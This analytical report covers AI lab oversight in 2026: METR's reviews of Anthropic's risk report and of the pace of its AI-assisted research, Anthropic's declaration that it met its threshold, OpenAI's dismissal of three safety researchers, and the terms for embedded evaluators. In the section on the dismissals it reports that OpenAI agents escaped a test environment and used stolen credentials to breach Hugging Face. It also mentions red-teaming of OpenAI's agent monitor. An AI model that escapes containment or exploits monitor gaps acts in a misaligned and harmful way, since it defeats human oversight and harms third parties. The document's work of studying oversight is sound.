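Anthropic gave three arguments for its "low" rating: its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in every setting without anyone knowing, and monitoring would probably catch most of the harm from milder problems. The company also had Claude review the assessment, which may have caught some mistakes. But Claude was hardly an independent critic, since Anthropic had trained it and it was one of the models being assessed.

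Anthropic also admitted in the report that, for eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (known as thezvi) was grateful for such disclosures. He wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but had not expected the company to reveal all of them. The gap shows that a safeguard at Anthropic could fail for most of a year before the company noticed, which is a reason to be careful with arguments that rely on its monitoring, even though this failure had nothing to do with misalignment.

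### METR's October review

METR reviewed the misalignment section first. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, describes the review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

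Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or its success in giving the models good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

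A safety case that depends on models being weak gets worse as the models improve. Suppose models needed another year of progress, at the old pace, before they could carry out serious sabotage. If the pace doubled, they would need only six months, about the time between Anthropic's February and August reports. A rating of "low" could then be correct when Anthropic published it and out of date before the next report. The rate of progress, which METR was already studying, therefore mattered to the misalignment case as well.

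### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and time with the researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it depended on the company's measurements of them.

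The team also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders usually date progress by public launches, but a model can help build its successor for months before it launches, and some models are never launched. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the Mythos models were a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

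METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the limit to well-specified tasks. Faster progress on these tasks, which someone can define clearly and grade, may not carry over to open-ended work such as deciding which experiment to run.

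### How firm was the doubling?

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Method | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
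| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included all developers. Anthropic's scores from before the speed-up may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

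The choice of baseline could also decide whether Anthropic had met its own threshold. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the average over a particular period. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Suppose its scores once rose by 12 points a year, then by 10 during METR's baseline period, and now rise by 20. Progress would be twice as fast as in the baseline period, but only about 1.7 times the fastest earlier rate.

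The second condition, that AI caused the speed-up, is even harder to check. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

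If METR's guess of 80% is right, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice the old rate. AI would then be multiplying the pace by $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$, so Anthropic could truthfully say both that its progress had doubled and that AI had not doubled it. In its August statement, Anthropic compared the pace of research with what it would be without AI, while the threshold is based on a comparison with past progress, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

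Individual researchers seem to have sped up far more than the company as a whole. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra argues that something like it must be true if AI has doubled overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure:

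$$2^2 = 4 \quad \text{to} \quad 3^2 = 9 \text{ times}.$$

Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and need more and more help to keep up the faster pace.

The same reasoning explains why outsiders with only public data estimated a smaller effect. In a note that July, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's claim that its staff were producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken up half of their time, a standard economic model implies that each researcher was $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$ times as productive. In Cotra's model, that would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and raise the overall pace of progress by only 30% to 50%. METR counted no gains outside coding, so the true effect was probably larger, but outsiders would have struggled to reach a doubling from the published figures alone.

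### What readers had to take on trust

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quoted the company's explanation that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted passages included the reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent speed-up, and an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

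Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research too, which is a reasonable concern. The redactions did not prevent METR from publishing an estimate more alarming than Anthropic's own public statement in August. But an outsider who doubts the 80% figure, for instance, has almost nothing to examine.

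On the same day METR published a companion to the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. METR's more cautious judgement fits the evidence for July better, given the spread of its estimates and the doubt about the baseline.

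### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

While METR worked on its assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It made both of its later statements about the threshold in amendments to its S-1, the document an American company files before such a sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The RSP with the current threshold takes effect |
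| 12 August | METR's team starts work at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic says AI has not yet made its research twice as fast |
| Late September | Anthropic puts the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it releases Opus 5.5 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its misalignment review |
| 29 October | METR's team finishes its work at Anthropic |
| First week of November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
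| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of a doubling and its companion review |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met the threshold |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the first concerns only Mythos 5.2 and the second concerns the progress Anthropic expects. Anthropic said it had based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore declared the threshold met without accepting METR's suggestion that it might have crossed it by July.

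### Did METR persuade Anthropic?

The dates suggest, but don't establish, that METR influenced Anthropic. Anthropic changed its wording from "may imminently meet" to "have met" the threshold within days of METR's assessment. METR could have influenced even the earlier statement, because Anthropic had to read METR's text before publication to decide what to redact, so it presumably knew the conclusions by then. METR had also complained that "less than two" was a misleading way to describe a number so close to two.

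METR had little room to move Anthropic's private estimate. The company's figure in August was just under two, and METR's estimate for October was about two. A weight of advice is almost meaningless when the estimates start so close together. If METR changed anything, it was probably what Anthropic was willing to say publicly about a number it already had. McCandlish's reaction fits this, since he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

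A second explanation is that both organisations were following the same data. METR's evidence came from Anthropic, and it grew stronger with newer internal models. Mowshowitz notes that the scores in the system card for a Haiku model had implied an acceleration of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR added the latest internal models. In September, two months before METR published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. If Mowshowitz is right that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, METR may have changed its mind more than Anthropic did.

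Shared data explains why the two estimates were close, but not why Anthropic made its declaration on 10 November. Anthropic can have gained little new evidence about the models in the few days between its two statements to investors. If it had been following only its own forecasts, it could have declared the threshold met in October or waited for its next risk report.

Securities law better explains the timing. Investors can sue a company if its S-1 omits or misstates something important, and after 5 November anyone could read that an independent evaluator thought Anthropic's progress had doubled. The phrase "may imminently meet" would then have looked out of date. Securities law makes it risky for a company to stay vague about whether it has met its own safety threshold, though it doesn't settle that question. If this explanation is right, METR still mattered, because its publication made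 the older wording harder to defend.

The declaration may have served Anthropic's interests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original October filing as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. AI-accelerated research is good news to an investor who accepts that plan. If the declaration also helped to sell shares, it is weaker evidence that Anthropic changed its mind than an admission that only cost it money.

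The three explanations fit together fairly well. The data had probably brought Anthropic close to the threshold by August, and the share sale forced it to describe its position to people who could sue. METR most likely contributed by making it hard for Anthropic to keep saying "not yet". METR's influence would be easier to judge if Anthropic had published the date of its decision, or an estimate written before it read METR's draft.

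### After the declaration

Meeting the threshold had few visible consequences in the first weeks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 the day before the declaration, and does not seem to have delayed any training or release because of it, or to have raised its rating of catastrophic risk at the same time. It had promised investors that it would let evaluators work inside the company, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic therefore changed what it said about the pace of its research but, as far as outsiders can tell, did not change what it did.

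METR calls the threshold an early warning, and thought Anthropic could have crossed it in July while the risk from its models was still low. An early warning is useful if it gives people time to act, but Cotra thinks they may not have much. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls that extrapolation naive, and bottlenecks could prevent that outcome. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, along with other evidence. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could let legislators read the full assessment without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

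## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the terms on which evaluators enter labs

METR's work at Anthropic relied on about fifteen interviews with people who could explain the company's figures. At OpenAI that autumn, a dispute over the dismissal of three safety researchers was partly about how one researcher had talked to METR. Weeks later, OpenAI let in METR and three other evaluators but restricted their contact with staff.

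### The dismissals

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

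On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published an open letter, which Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that communications about their dismissal had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They addressed it to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which Paul Christiano had joined in September.

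OpenAI replied the next day. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had not explained further. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Chan reports no separate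 allegation against Wang.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Korbak doesn't deny talking to METR, and Balesni doesn't deny sharing material. The dispute is about whether they went beyond what OpenAI allowed, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the messages and the rules. OpenAI had promised less than a month earlier to let evaluators in, so it must have expected the dismissals to bring bad publicity. Since it went ahead anyway, it probably considered the breach serious, but that doesn't show that the breach was serious or that dismissal was a fair response.

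The dismissals give other employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share a good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible, even if OpenAI was honestly enforcing a reasonable rule.

### What evaluators need and what labs must protect

An evaluator with access to every file in a company would still need someone to say which ones matter. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Written questions to the company are a poor substitute for that help. For example, Anthropic's first answer to METR's 2025 question about training pressure was wrong.

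Suppose ten employees know about a fault in a lab's monitoring, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If the evaluator may talk to only two of the ten, the chance falls to 36%. If a dismissal also makes those two more cautious, so that each has only a 5% chance of mentioning the fault, it falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and a lab might well approve the employees who know most. But the example shows how limits on contact and fear of speaking can together make an evaluator much less likely to hear about a fault, even when nobody orders employees to keep quiet.

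Labs do have real secrets to protect, though. Details of how a company trains its models are very valuable to competitors, and a description of a gap in its monitoring could help an attacker. Evaluators can lose secrets too. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

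METR has its own rules for protecting labs' secrets, which sort information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but don't help if a lab's employee sends an evaluator something the lab never agreed to share. OpenAI could therefore argue that enforcing its own rules makes access possible, because a company that can't control what evaluators receive will be reluctant to let them in.

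OpenAI does protect some staff who speak up. Its Raising Concerns Policy bans retaliation, and since April 2024 employees have been able to report problems anonymously at any hour. OpenAI also says they have the right to go to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. But that right may not cover an employee who tells METR more than the company has authorised, because METR is a private nonprofit. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, security and employee relations teams handle reports of possible violations, so those reports don't necessarily reach anyone outside the company.

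### Two promises of "employee-like" access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic announced its arrangement first, on 15 October, a week after the fired researchers published their letter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Their access to internal tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the lab they assess and should not depend on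 it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms in unusual detail, so they can be compared with METR's at Anthropic.

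| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | The risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert the ways people align and control them | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
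| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI agrees to. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire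 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR also took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it can afford to refuse companies' money, but it accepts free access to their models. Money therefore probably influences these evaluators less than the fear of losing access.

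### Redactions, delays and conversations

The new terms allow Anthropic to make narrow redactions, which sounds better than the terms of METR's November review of Anthropic's August risk report. Those terms let the company remove any non-public information, and it withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the pace of the company's research. The new wording might not have prevented this, because Anthropic lists computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects, and METR needed facts about both to work out why the research had sped up.

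OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. The seven principles for outside assessors that it published in September include allowing time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if an evaluator has found a way to evade the company's monitoring. It does more harm if the finding bears on a decision OpenAI is about to make, since the public might learn of the finding only after the company has acted.

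The rule against publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (late September 2026) argued that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. It said that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the public will learn only about released ones.

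Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. If it finds something alarming in an unreleased model, the committee will hear about it even if nobody else does. That could change a decision without any public sign of who was responsible.

Apollo's terms on talking to staff come closest to the issue in the October dispute. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. An employee who worries that a manager has hidden a problem would therefore have to let the company know about the conversation. METR, by contrast, could contact employees privately in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025.

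Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the logs, it can report the gap. If it can't find them and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm it and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule would stop a mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. It also means that tips are most useful when they lead to a document, and that what an employee knows may be of little use if nobody wrote it down.

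OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What the critics want

Korbak thought the November terms broke Altman's promise. He wrote that evaluators need real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

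These critics are right about the pledge, and Mowshowitz agrees with them. He still welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the assessors are credible. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. He finds the claim plausible, but the companies promised less in the accord than Altman offered.

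Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic announced the terms a month after Gyges wrote this, but they don't fix the problem of revocable authority. Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

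The objection about social ties is harder to assess. Friends may share mistakes and may find it awkward to embarrass each other. But METR has since published an estimate of Anthropic's progress that was more alarming than the company's own public statement, so the ties did not prevent it from disagreeing.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because companies don't make standard claims that anyone could check and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If so, even an evaluator with full access can offer little more than an informed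 opinion. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that many people can argue about what it means. That would help with shared blind spots but not with the secrets that labs have good reason to keep.

### No findings yet

By 5 December, none of OpenAI's four assessors seems to have published a finding under the November agreements. Transluce was due to start only that month and work until about mid-January. Apollo plans two reports, one on whether training rewards models for subverting control and one on testing, internal use and detection, but its pilot lasts four months.

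METR has already published findings about OpenAI under earlier arrangements. On 22 October, two weeks after the fired researchers' letter, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. So the dismissals did not end METR's work with OpenAI, though they may have affected what OpenAI staff are willing to tell METR.

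Transluce's report may offer the first evidence of how the new terms work in practice. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and it has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
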